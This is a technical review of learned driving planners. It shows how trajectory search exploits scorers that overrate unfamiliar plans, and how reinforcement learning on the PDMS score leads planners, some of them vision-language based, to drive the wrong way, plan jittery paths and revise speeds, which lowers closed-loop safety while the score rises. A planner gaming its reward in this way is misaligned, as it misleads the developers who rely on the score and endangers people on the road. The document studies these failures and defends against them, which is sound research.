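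A learned driving simulator is unlikely to reach that figure, since δ is set by the worst prediction for any state and action, including situations that never appeared in the training data. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because the paper constructs a two-state example in which the inversion is exactly as large as the bound allows. A particular simulator may still do much better than the bound if its worst errors are in situations that no policy reaches. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states and actions, while a car's camera images and steering vary continuously. For a real planner, the size of the inversions has to be measured by driving with the optimised policy and comparing the outcome with the model's predictions.

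## Searching for trajectories that a learned scorer rates highly

A system can put heavy optimisation pressure on a risk critic without training anything, by repeatedly generating new trajectories near the ones the critic has rated best so far. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, June 2026) describes a search of this kind, called TOAD. Ordinary selectors can only choose from a list of candidates, so they return a poor trajectory when every candidate is poor. To avoid this, TOAD searches for better trajectories that are not on the list, while keeping the weights of the planner and the scorer frozen. Since only the search changes, its results show how search pressure affects a scorer, separately from any effects of training.

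### The cross-entropy method

TOAD uses the cross-entropy method, a standard optimiser that needs a score for each candidate but no gradients. The candidates are sequences of controls, because randomly drawn positions would form jagged paths that no car could follow. Each sequence consists of an acceleration and a turning rate for each of eight half-second steps, 16 numbers in all. A simplified vehicle model converts controls into a trajectory and can also recover the controls from a trajectory. At each planning step, the search runs as follows:

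1. The base planner proposes trajectories and selects one. TOAD converts them all to controls and centres a bell curve for each control on the selected trajectory. The curve's width is half the spread of the planner's own proposals, subject to a small minimum.
2. TOAD draws 64 control sequences from these curves.
3. The vehicle model rolls each sequence out into a trajectory, starting from the car's current speed.
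4. The frozen scorer rates each trajectory, and TOAD subtracts two penalties from the rating.
5. TOAD keeps the best eight sequences, an eighth of the sample, known as the elites.
6. It moves the centre of each curve to the mean of the elites, sets the width to their standard deviation, and returns to step 2.

Planners that generate their proposals afresh in each scene get five rounds. Planners that choose from a fixed list of more than 8,000 trajectories get 100. The quantity that the search maximises is

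J(u) = S(u) − 0.5 · ‖u − u₀‖² − 0.05 · C(u)

where u is a control sequence, S(u) is the scorer's rating of the resulting trajectory, and u₀ is the planner's original choice. The middle term is the anchor, which penalises distance from that choice. Because the distance is squared, changing one acceleration by 0.2 m/s² costs 0.02, while changing it by 1 m/s² costs 0.5. C(u) adds up squared violations of fixed comfort limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. It follows exactly from the controls, so no network has to estimate it.

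The anchor and the narrow starting curves create a trust region, the area around the planner's chosen trajectory where the designers expect the scorer to be accurate. Xu and colleagues warn that outside this region, the search can drift towards trajectories whose high scores are unreliable.

Suppose the curve for one acceleration starts with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² and the rating simply rises with harder braking. The best 8 of 64 draws average about 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, so the first refit moves the curve by about 0.3 m/s² and narrows it to about two-fifths of its width. Later steps are smaller, and the search levels off a little over 0.5 m/s² from its starting point, even without an anchor. If the rating depends on many of the 16 controls at once, the curves narrow more slowly and the search can go much further.

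After the last round, TOAD takes the mean of the final curves rather than the best-rated sample. It compares this trajectory with the planner's original one, and the car follows whichever has the higher rating after the comfort penalty. The chosen trajectory therefore never rates lower than the original by this measure, but it is not guaranteed to be better in practice.

### The same search with three scorers

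The main experiment uses NAVSIM's hard test set, which has 450 difficult recorded scenes and 5,462 artificial follow-up scenes. Scores there are much lower than on the standard scenes. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the base planners, DrivoR, which generates 64 trajectories per scene and rates them with its own scoring network. Searching with that scorer raised DrivoR's EPDMS from 54.6 to 56.3. A rule-based planner given the true positions of all road users scores 56.6. The search mostly improved safety while reducing progress. In the follow-up scenes, drivable-area compliance rose from 91.6 to 94.0, while progress fell from 75.7 to 74.1.

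Xu and colleagues then ran the search with scorers from two other planners, GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2. DrivoR's EPDMS fell from 54.6 to 24.7 with GTRS-A's scorer and to 40.1 with SparseDriveV2's. They repeated the test on two more base planners: iPad, which generates and refines its own proposals, and Hydra-MDP, which selects from a fixed list. As a control, they used each scorer to re-rank the base planner's original proposals without search.

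| EPDMS on the hard test set | iPad | Hydra-MDP | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner unchanged | 34.7 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Re-ranking with GTRS-A's scorer | 34.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Search with GTRS-A's scorer | 23.9 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Re-ranking with SparseDriveV2's scorer | 30.3 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| Search with SparseDriveV2's scorer | 34.6 | 29.6 | 40.1 |
| Re-ranking with DrivoR's scorer | 45.6 | 37.3 | 54.6 |
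| Search with DrivoR's scorer | 49.8 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

The drop in measured driving score from 54.6 to 24.7 is exploitation in the strict sense. TOAD replaces the planner's trajectory only with one that has a higher estimated score after subtracting the comfort penalty, so the estimate improved in the same scenes where the measured score got worse. The search found trajectories that the scorer overrated, though the resulting harm was only simulated.

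The two scorers failed differently, though. GTRS-A's scorer did almost no harm when it re-ranked the proposals of iPad and Hydra-MDP, but did damage once the search could produce new trajectories. On DrivoR, it lost 16 points when re-ranking and another 14 when searching. With SparseDriveV2's scorer, re-ranking was worse than searching on all three planners. That scorer already failed when choosing among another planner's proposals, so its poor results are weak evidence about the effect of search pressure. The search may have limited the damage, since it stays near the planner's original choice while re-ranking can pick any proposal.

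### Why ranking tests miss the weakness

Xu and colleagues suggest that the scorers' training explains the difference. The scorers in GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 learned to rate a fixed list of trajectories, so they had no training examples for any other trajectory. DrivoR's scorer learned to rate the trajectories its generator produced, which changed as the generator learned.

Kirby and colleagues also kept DrivoR's generator and scorer separate. The scorer receives only a fresh encoding of the finished trajectory, not the generator's internal features. The scorer's training signal is not passed back to the generator either, so training never pushes the generator towards trajectories that the current scorer overrates. The separation also improved ordinary selection. On validation scenes, PDMS was 84.7 with a single shared network, 86.8 with two networks that were not fully separated, and 90.0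 with full separation.

A fixed-list scorer can do very well on a standard benchmark because the benchmark tests it on the list it was trained on. *SparseDriveV2* combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles into 262,144 possible trajectories. Its scorer first rates paths and speeds separately, then rates combinations of the best ones in more detail. The planner scores 92.0 PDMS and 90.1 EPDMS on the standard scenes. In the same paper, lengthening Hydra-MDP's list from 1,024 to 16,384 trajectories kept raising its EPDMS, from 85.0 to 87.4. A longer list therefore need not hurt performance if the scorer has trained on every entry.

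Testing on unfamiliar trajectories is a stricter check, but it can still miss the problem. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a close relative of GTRS-A, which had trained only on a fixed list of trajectories, on 100 new proposals per scene. Its picks scored 36.7 EPDMS, against 25.6 for a random pick, so it could rank trajectories it had never seen. (These figures predate a correction to the benchmark and are not comparable with those in the table.) But the proposals came from a generator trained to imitate human drivers, and nobody had optimised them against the scorer. A set of 100 human-like trajectories may contain none of the scorer's worst overestimates. Five rounds of TOAD try 320 trajectories, and each round concentrates on the region where the previous ratings were highest.

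Small departures from the listed trajectories can change the true score sharply. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the official score around the human driver's endpoint in 16 scenes. In one scene where the car has to stop, the high-scoring region was only 30 centimetres wide, and moving the requested endpoint sideways by 5 centimetres changed PDMS from 100 to 0. A scorer that has learned ratings for a list of trajectories has to estimate where such sharp changes occur between them.

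The training explanation is plausible but unproven, and Xu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They compared only three scorers, which also differ in other ways. The DrivoR model they used had trained on 134,000 simulated examples as well as recorded driving, and the simulated data had raised its own EPDMS from 48.3 to 54.6. GTRS-A's developers used only recorded scenes. Kirby and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same image network and no simulated data, in which GTRS's list and scorer reached 45.8 and DrivoR's own approach reached 48.3. But they tested how well each method selects trajectories, not how its scorer holds up under search. Settling the question would require training one copy of a scorer on a fixed list and another on freely generated trajectories, then running the same search against both.

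### Limits on the search

More search is not always better, even with DrivoR's scorer. On iPad, EPDMS peaked after five rounds and then declined. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect match between the learned score and the official one. For example, the scorer does not directly model the comfort term that compares successive plans. Removing the anchor lowered EPDMS by 4.5 points on DrivoR and 4.1 on iPad. Raising the minimum width of the turning-rate curves to at least four times its default, which widens the search, lowered it by 3.1 points on DrivoR and 7.3 on iPad.

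These results come from a validation set with only eight groups of scenes, so a complete failure in one group can lower the average by up to 12.5 points. Rao and colleagues' reproduction of TOAD on DrivoR lost 5.1 points on this set but gained 1.1 on the full hard test. The validation results support the idea of a trust region, but they are too few to establish five rounds as a general limit, and Hydra-MDP gained almost nine points on the full test with 100 rounds.

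Xu and colleagues tested two safeguards together for unreliable scorers. The first, confidence stopping, ends the search early if the scorer's confidence in the elites falls below 80 percent of its initial value. The second keeps the original trajectory unless the base planner's own scorer also rates the new one higher. On DrivoR, the safeguards raised the result from 24.7 to 54.2 with GTRS-A's scorer, and from 40.1 to 54.8 with SparseDriveV2's.

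This only brings the system back to about where it was without search, 54.6. The veto also had an unusual advantage because the second scorer was DrivoR's, the only one of the three that could guide the search by itself. A designer with such a scorer would do better to search with it directly. The experiment therefore shows that a good scorer can block a bad one's mistakes, but not whether two mediocre scorers could do the same for each other. It also does not separate the effects of the two safeguards, since both were on at once.

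Despite the average gains, TOAD with DrivoR's scorer also did worse than the unchanged planner in 21 to 35 percent of the hard scenes across DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad. Most of these losses were slight reductions in progress, but in 5 to 17 percent of scenes the score fell by more than 10 points. The severe cases on the hard set mostly involved leaving the drivable area in narrow corridors.

### When the score leaves something out

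Even with an accurate scorer, a search can produce worse driving if the score being estimated ignores part of the task. PDMS, for example, gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. *When the Score Becomes the Target*, an audit from September 2026, followed the candidate with the highest predicted PDMS through TOAD's search on the hard scenes. Within one round, this candidate's official PDMS improved, as the scorer had predicted, by 0.8 points. But its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91, and its EPDMS, which counts direction, fell from 80.9 to 79.5. Later rounds changed these results little. (The values are higher than the two-stage results above because the audit scored single plans here.)

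The car follows the average of the elites, not the highest-rated candidate, and only after the anchor and comfort penalties and the final comparison with the planner's own choice. After ten rounds, direction compliance was 0.931 for the trajectory TOAD would drive and 0.906 for the highest-rated candidate. Averaging and staying close to the original plan seem to avoid some of the damage, although the audit did not test the parts of the procedure separately.

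Adding the missing quantity to the objective also helped. The version of TOAD built for EPDMS predicts direction as one of its subscores, and search raised compliance slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 in the original scenes and from 0.937 to 0.939 in the follow-up scenes. The two versions also use different trained models and weights, so the comparison is only suggestive. A more accurate scorer would not have prevented the decline under PDMS, because the target itself omits direction.

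### Closed-loop results

Since NAVSIM does not test driving in a closed loop, Xu and colleagues also ran DrivoR with and without TOAD in HUGSIM, a simulator that does, using camera images rendered from reconstructed real streets. HUGSIM's driving score combines route completion with safety and comfort:

| Source of the scenes | DrivoR | DrivoR with TOAD |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
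| nuScenes | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| PandaSet | 35.1 | 38.0 |
| Waymo | 44.2 | 42.8 |

The collision subscore improved on all four sets. On nuScenes, for example, it rose from 57.0 to 69.1. On three of the sets the car completed less of its route, and on Waymo this outweighed the safety gain. Neither planner had trained on HUGSIM, which makes the improvement more convincing, but the low collision subscores show that both still crashed often.

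The audit adds a second closed-loop test on 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them or in similar ones. The car replanned every half second for four seconds while other traffic repeated its recorded motion. TOAD raised PDMS from 84.3 to 91.6 when a simulated controller tracked the plans, and from 76.1 to 85.4 when the simulator placed the car exactly where each plan said. In an earlier run with exact placement, the car left the road in 19 scenes with TOAD, compared with 41 without it. TOAD had lowered the score by 0.7 points when single plans were tested without feedback on the same scenes, so that test alone would not have shown the benefit.

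All these closed-loop runs used DrivoR's scorer. The collapse with GTRS-A's scorer is known only from NAVSIM's short simulations, and no one has tested how often a car guided by that scorer would crash in a continuous drive.

### Search against selection in DriveTTO

TOAD gives most of its base planners two things at once, a search and a better scorer. Rao and colleagues separated them in November 2026. They took five planners, gave each one DrivoR's scorer, and compared TOAD with simply re-ranking the planner's own top 64 proposals. They also tested DriveTTO-S, the single-scorer version of a search they had developed themselves. The PDMS results on NAVSIM's standard scenes were:

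| Planner | Unchanged | Top 64 re-ranked | TOAD | DriveTTO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | 87.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| GTRS | 90.9 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.8 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| iPad | 91.8 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| RAP-DINO | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 94.6 |

Re-ranking alone beat TOAD on four of the five planners. Most of the improvement on these scenes came from the better scorer, and DriveTTO-S added only 0.2 to 0.6 points beyond re-ranking. Search helps more on the hard scenes, where the original proposals are often poor. In Xu and colleagues' test on those scenes, iPad scored 45.6 with re-ranking and 49.8 with search.

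A further experiment shows that DrivoR's scorer, which works well inside TOAD's trust region, overrates bad trajectories when the search ranges more widely. Rao and colleagues added 960 candidates to each of six planners' top 64, with more than half of the additions coming from searches guided by DrivoR's predicted scores. For all six planners, including DrivoR, the best trajectory in the pool improved by 0.2 to 1.5 PDMS points, but the one that DrivoR's scorer selected became worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points. Similarly, in the earlier example, adding eight unfamiliar trajectories to the list made the car's choice more dangerous.

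Adding a second scorer, from a planner called ChainFlow, recovered 1.5 to 2.3 points, which brought the results roughly level with those before the expansion or slightly above them. With both scorers, a candidate can replace the current plan only if DrivoR's scorer predicts a gain and ChainFlow's predicts no loss, and the smaller predicted gain determines its rank. The second scorer helped both by choosing better among the candidates and by rejecting bad replacements. Each effect added more than a point when tested separately, but the two gains overlap and cannot be summed.

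The full DriveTTO system applies this caution throughout its search. It first looks for better endpoints near the planner's proposals, then refines the path. One branch then blends in other proposals while another adjusts the controls, and a last step combines their results. The branches and the last step keep the current trajectory unless both scorers predict an improvement. On the standard scenes, DriveTTO raised ChainFlow's PDMS from 94.9 to 95.5, while a cross-entropy search with a similar running time reached 95.1.

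ChainFlow alone scored zero in 198 of the 12,146 scenes, meaning it crashed or left the road. DriveTTO raised about 102 of these scores above zero, but it scored zero in 41 scenes where ChainFlow alone had not. It also lowered the score by more than 20 points in 118 scenes, most of which had started with a very high score. Both scorers can be wrong about the same trajectory, and once the system accepts a bad update, later steps compare new candidates with that update instead of the original plan.

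Stricter checks against the original plan reduced these losses but also blocked repairs. Adding a check early in the search cut large losses from 118 to 52 and repaired failures from 102 to 52. Checking only the final output against the original plan left 21 large losses and 11 repairs.

In HUGSIM, a version of DriveTTO raised the overall driving score from DrivoR's 34.0 to 38.1 under the same navigation commands. But the simulator pauses until each plan is ready, and the full system takes about 1.3 seconds per plan on the standard scenes, so it is not yet clear whether a moving car would see the same gain. Rao and colleagues also chose their settings using scenes from the evaluation sets, and they note that the improvements need to be confirmed on independent recordings.

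## Planners trained by reinforcement learning on a driving score

Some of the failures in trajectory search occurred because a learned scorer misjudged plans unlike those in its training data. Training a planner on the official NAVSIM score avoids that problem, because a simulation computes the score from the recorded positions of all road users. This is equivalent to using a critic that reproduces its target perfectly, so if the planner still learns to drive badly, the cause is the score or how developers use it.

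Morui Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of released planners in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, the audit that also tracked driving direction during TOAD's search. One planner in each pair had learned only by imitating human drivers, while the other had then been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a planner more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most reinforcement learning of this kind uses a method called GRPO, largely because it works well for language models. The planner samples a group of trajectories for one scene, the simulation scores each of them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples eight trajectories per scene and scores about 3.7 million in each training stage. Developers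 can also replace the simulation with a network that predicts PDMS, as in *DriveReward* (2026).

### From a requested trajectory to a score

A planner's trajectory is only a request, and it passes through four steps before it becomes a score:

1. **Execution.** A controller drives a simulated car along the requested trajectory. NAVSIM uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which balances staying close to the path against steering and accelerating hard, together with a simple model of how a car moves.
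2. **Measurement.** The scorer measures the resulting motion, including its acceleration, its progress and its distance from other vehicles.
3. **Subscores.** It converts the measurements into numbers between 0 and 1, often by checking them against a threshold.
4. **Aggregation.** The PDMS formula combines the subscores.

For a requested trajectory u, the score is therefore

S(u) = G(h(m(T(u))))

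where T is execution, m is measurement, h is the conversion to subscores and G is aggregation. If D is one measured behaviour, such as peak acceleration, and c = h(D) is its subscore, then the score responds to a small change in D by

∂S/∂D = ∂G/∂c × h′(D)

The first factor is zero if the formula omits the subscore. The second is zero if D can change without crossing a threshold. The controller can also smooth away a change in the request before anyone measures it. Zhu and colleagues tested these three blind spots (omission, thresholds and execution). A blind spot only removes the penalty for a behaviour. Training increases the behaviour only if the behaviour also helps with something the score rewards, or if the policy drifts towards it by chance.

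### Testing the three blind spots

To measure how much PDMS penalises wrong-way driving, Zhu and colleagues shifted route-following trajectories sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. They kept pairs in which both versions avoided collisions, stayed on the road and made nearly equal progress, and checked the lane directions against a map. This left 42 pairs from 37 hard scenes. The wrong-way trajectories averaged 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.002 points out of 100. With direction compliance as a multiplier, as in EPDMS, the difference would have been about 80 points.

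Comfort counts towards PDMS only as a pass or a fail. Across 24 planner configurations and all of NAVSIM's standard scenes, plans failed the comfort test in 410 of 291,504 cases, or 0.14 percent. One of the test's six checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. Since the comfort term almost always equals 1, it adds the same amount to nearly every plan's score and does little to steer training towards smoother plans.

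Very different plans therefore often get the same score. One of the planners, DiffusionDrive v2, proposes 800 candidates per scene, and in 274 of the 450 hard scenes several of them tied for the highest PDMS. The average tie involved about 147 candidates. Heading jitter adds up the changes in turning rate from one half-second step to the next, so a steady curve has a jitter of zero. Among the tied candidates, it ranged from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians.

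Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort term with a continuous one would help only a little. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous terms on DiffusionDrive v2's existing plans, and the planner kept 65 to 98 percent of its lead over the version trained by imitation. One reason is that a continuous term still measures the motion after the controller has smoothed it.

This smoothing can hide large changes in a plan. ReCogDrive-2B is a planner built on a vision-language model. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's planned positions by averaging each one with its neighbours, while keeping the planned headings. This removed at least 70 percent of the jitter and moved the waypoints by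 about 40 centimetres on average, but PDMS changed by less than one point. They also evened out the planned speeds of another planner, Qwen-Drive. The fastest planned change of speed fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², but PDMS fell by only 0.02 points.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The paired planners help to show whether training moves planners into these blind spots. On NAVSIM's standard scenes, the scores before and after reinforcement learning were:

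| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
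| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

PDMS rose in every pair. In the DiffusionDrive pair and both ReCogDrive pairs, the car also drove the wrong way more often, kept to its lane less well and planned much more jittery paths. The DiffusionDrive pair compares two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the difference. DiffusionDrive's small gain in EPDMS and Qwen-Drive's small loss in direction compliance are both within the margin of error.

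The gains in PDMS are real, though. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark of driving models that combine vision and language, includes three pairs of ReCogDrive-2B planners, before and after reinforcement learning, which added 4.1 to 4.8 points. Between 52 and 57 percent of the gain came from scenes in which the plan scored zero before reinforcement learning, because it caused a collision or left the road, but not afterward. In the same benchmark, however, standard reinforcement learning made a planner that had been trained to cope with degraded camera images slightly more sensitive to them. On heavily blurred images, the planner made more progress but kept less safety margin.

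NoRD shows that a planner can optimise an incomplete score without getting worse at what the score leaves out. Its developers also used PDMS as the reward, and its PDMS rose by more than twice as much as any other planner's. Direction compliance and lane keeping improved, and jitter fell. Its reported progress also rose, although its plans became slower and shorter on average. This is because PDMS counts progress as zero when a plan crashes or leaves the road, and the share of plans that avoided both rose from 81.7 to 92.3 percent. Among those plans, progress barely changed.

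NoRD had more room to improve, because its imitation-trained version drove much worse than the others. Even after reinforcement learning, its direction compliance was slightly below the level to which ReCogDrive-2B's had fallen. Another explanation, which Zhu and colleagues regard as possible but untested, is that NoRD selects from a fixed list of trajectories derived from human driving, which limits how strange its plans can become. Testing this would require training the same planner with and without the list.

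On the official two-stage version of EPDMS, where the planners worked from rendered images rather than recorded ones, the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared for both ReCogDrive sizes and Qwen-Drive. Their combined scores changed by less than one point, which is within the margin of error, while NoRD's rose from 17.8 to 25.7. In the first stage, the term for consistency between successive plans fell by 44 to 56 points for the three planners that did not gain. Since this term has a weight of 2 out of 16, that drop alone can lower the score by 5 to 7 points, enough to cancel most of the improvement they had shown on recorded images.

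### The reversal in a closed loop

Inconsistent plans matter more when a car has to act on a series of them. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran the pairs in a closed loop on the 288 failure-prone scenes from the TOAD test. The scenes come from *World Engine* (2026), a system that turns recorded drives into photorealistic simulations. As in that test, each drive lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second and traffic that did not react to the car.

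Each planner drove every scene in two ways. Under tracking, the LQR controller followed the plan as in the official score. Under playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said it would be half a second later, at the speed implied by the planned positions. Everything else stayed the same, and each planner's first plan in a scene was identical under both methods. The PDMS results, with changes calculated before rounding, were:

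| Planner | Tracking, before → after | Change | Playback, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | +21.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | +15.8 | 69.0 → 49.0 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | +13.6 | 78.7 → 39.8 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | +18.6 | 51.6 → 67.2 | +15.6 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved three of the four planners under tracking and clearly worsened them under playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 under tracking but rose from 26 to 111 under playback. NoRD improved under both, as did TOAD's search.

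The single-plan results gave little warning of this. Qwen-Drive had looked like one of the healthier planners, with almost no increase in jitter and no clear loss of direction compliance. Its reward also included a term for staying close to the human driver's path. But reinforcement learning had made its planned speeds more uneven, and its errors turned out to be in speed.

When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed and switched from tracking to playback, the score after reinforcement learning fell by half a point, which is within the margin of error. The large loss appeared when the planner repeatedly replanned from the positions and speeds that playback had produced.

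The successive plans show how this can happen. Suppose a plan sets the car's speed at 5.0 m/s after half a second and 4.5 m/s after a full second. Playback sets the car to 5.0 m/s and asks for a new plan. If the planner kept to its earlier intention, the new plan would specify 4.5 m/s for the next half second. Instead it specifies 6.7 m/s, an upward revision of 2.2 m/s for the same moment. The car's change in speed is the sum of the slowdown it had planned and the revision:

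(4.5 − 5.0) + (6.7 − 4.5) = +1.7 m/s

The new plan may again have the car slow down later, and the next plan may again raise the speed. Every plan then includes a slowdown that the car never carries out.

Qwen-Drive followed this pattern. Its average revision under playback rose from −0.27 m/s before reinforcement learning to +2.17 m/s after it. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 percent of its plans slowed the car between half a second and one second. Even so, there were 196 scenes in which all seven revisions were upward, compared with one for the imitation-trained version. In one case, chosen as an illustration, the car approached a junction at about 18 km/h, reached 62 km/h within four seconds and left the road.

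ReCogDrive's plans deteriorated in a different way, with some moving the car forward in the first half second and back in the next. In the same earlier runs, the number of ReCogDrive-2B's 2,288 plans with a reversal of more than half a metre rose from 13 before reinforcement learning to 528 after it. For the larger version, the number rose from 1 to 646.

A natural explanation is that the controller smoothed away these irregularities during scoring, so training would not have penalized them. Zhu and colleagues consider this possible but have not isolated the effect. The speed revisions accompany the drop in score, but the experiment does not show how much of the drop they cause. Under tracking, Qwen-Drive's plans still revised the speed upwards, by 0.58 m/s on average, even though its score improved. The rendered images may also contribute. Replacing recorded images with rendered ones lowered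 PDMS by about 8 points before reinforcement learning and about 7 after it, so rendering affects both versions similarly at the start of a scene. This comparison does not show whether the same holds once the car has moved far from the recorded route, where rendering quality is worse.

### Whether playback is a fair test

Playback can move a car backwards between two steps or change its speed instantly, which a real car can't do because it has mass and a controller. A planner trained with a controller would normally also be deployed with one, and Zhu and colleagues write that a planner and controller working well together is not a failure of the benchmark. Playback also calculates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart, so a 10-centimetre error in position can become a 1 m/s error in speed.

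However, all four imitation-trained planners scored 5 to 11 points higher under playback than under tracking, and NoRD still gained from reinforcement learning, so playback is not simply a harder test. If a planner's output makes sense as a path, the car should be able to follow it exactly without leaving the road. Playback is also in ordinary use. *World Engine* describes an LQR controller, but according to Zhu and colleagues, its released evaluation program uses playback.

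The tracking results are probably the better guide to how these planners would perform in a car with a similar controller, and on that evidence reinforcement learning made them safer. The playback results show that the improvement depends on the controller, so a developer who replaces it would need to test the planner again. Because the two methods are extremes, a more informative test would use several realistic controllers, including slow or poorly tuned ones, but nobody has yet run one on these pairs. In the earlier playback runs with traffic that could react to the car, Qwen-Drive's score also fell, from 76.6 to 40.8, so the reversal does not depend on traffic ignoring the car. All of the harm was simulated, in short scenes selected for their difficulty.

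### Correlation between planners

These reversals seem to conflict with the rank correlation of 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found between PDMS and closed-loop driving. Their closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, each scored by multiplying route completion by a penalty for each infraction. Only eight of the 15 planners they collected had the necessary scores from both benchmarks, so the 95 percent interval for the correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.98 by a standard approximation. Repeated runs of the same planner on Bench2Drive also differ by about 5 points.

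One exception, a planner called SafeDrive, had the best scores of the eight planners for collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, but ranked third on PDMS and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its Bench2Drive rank to its caution, since Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.7 when a car drives too slowly. No formula that rewards each of the NAVSIM subscores could fully reproduce the Bench2Drive ranking, because SafeDrive ranks below VADv2 there despite beating it on progress and all three safety measures.

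More importantly, the correlation is across different planners, while reinforcement learning changes one planner. The eight planners differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, and a better design may improve both scores. Wang and colleagues do not claim causation, and warn that the relationship within one type of planner could be stronger or weaker than between types.

### Training on the consequences of a plan

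*World Engine* provides a test within a single planner. It takes a planner trained by imitation and continues training it on different kinds of data, using a reward with the same form as PDMS. It then tests the resulting planners on single plans and in a closed loop on the 288 rare scenes. Success in the closed loop means finishing the four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | PDMS, common scenes | PDMS, rare scenes | Closed-loop success (%) | Closed-loop progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
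|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Fixed synthetic versions of rare scenes | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Driving in simulated rare scenes | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with varied traffic behaviour | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

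Training on recordings of common scenes raised the single-plan score on both common and rare scenes but lowered closed-loop success by four percentage points, or about 12 scenes. Training on recordings of rare scenes raised the single-plan score on rare scenes by 12 points but did not improve success. Training on fixed synthetic scenes gave the highest single-plan score on rare scenes and a high success rate but the least progress, so the planner seems to have become safer partly by driving more cautiously. The planner did best overall when it trained by driving in simulation, where it experienced the effects of its own actions and met varied traffic.

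These figures have no margins of error, and a difference of 12 scenes could be partly chance. It is also unclear whether the published runs used tracking or playback. Still, the figures are relevant to explaining NoRD's success, because World Engine's planner also selects from a fixed list of trajectories, yet its closed-loop success fell after training on common scenes. A fixed list therefore doesn't guarantee that gains will carry over.

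World Engine also applied the full method to a commercial driving system from Huawei. In simulated tests on the vehicle's own computer, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5 percent. On about 200 kilometres of roads in Shanghai, the retrained system needed no safety intervention and the original needed one. The simulated result suggests that the method can help a much stronger planner, but one intervention is too few to compare safety on the road.

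Adding larger safety penalties to a single-plan reward has been less successful. Ma and colleagues subtracted an extra penalty for collisions and for leaving the road while training the part of their planner that chooses positions and, in a separate run, the part that chooses headings. Neither run improved PDMS or reduced the average safety cost on the test scenes. The headings run reduced the number of scenes with collisions from 204 to 201 but increased the number in which the car left the road from 497 to 522. PDMS is already zero for most such failures, so the extra penalty added little new information to training.

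*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more effective change. Its experiments start from one imitation-trained planner and vary what happens in training after the planner produces a trajectory. When training only scored the trajectory, the planner succeeded in 78.1 percent of closed-loop tests. The paper traces the failures to an offset in the plans, which the car executes again each time it replans. When training also updated the car's position and motion after each plan, so that the planner had to continue from there, success rose to 95.2 percent. Updating the camera images as well gave 93.0 percent, so the new images brought no further improvement on this test.

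## World models that imagine collisions away

The planners in the last section improved most when they trained in a simulation that kept running after each plan. Hand-built simulators look different from real streets, and many contain traffic that doesn't react to the car, so some developers train a world model on recorded driving instead. A typical model takes the current camera image and a candidate trajectory and generates a video of the next few seconds, which researchers call an imagined future. A reward function then scores the video using measurements such as how close the car comes to a pedestrian.

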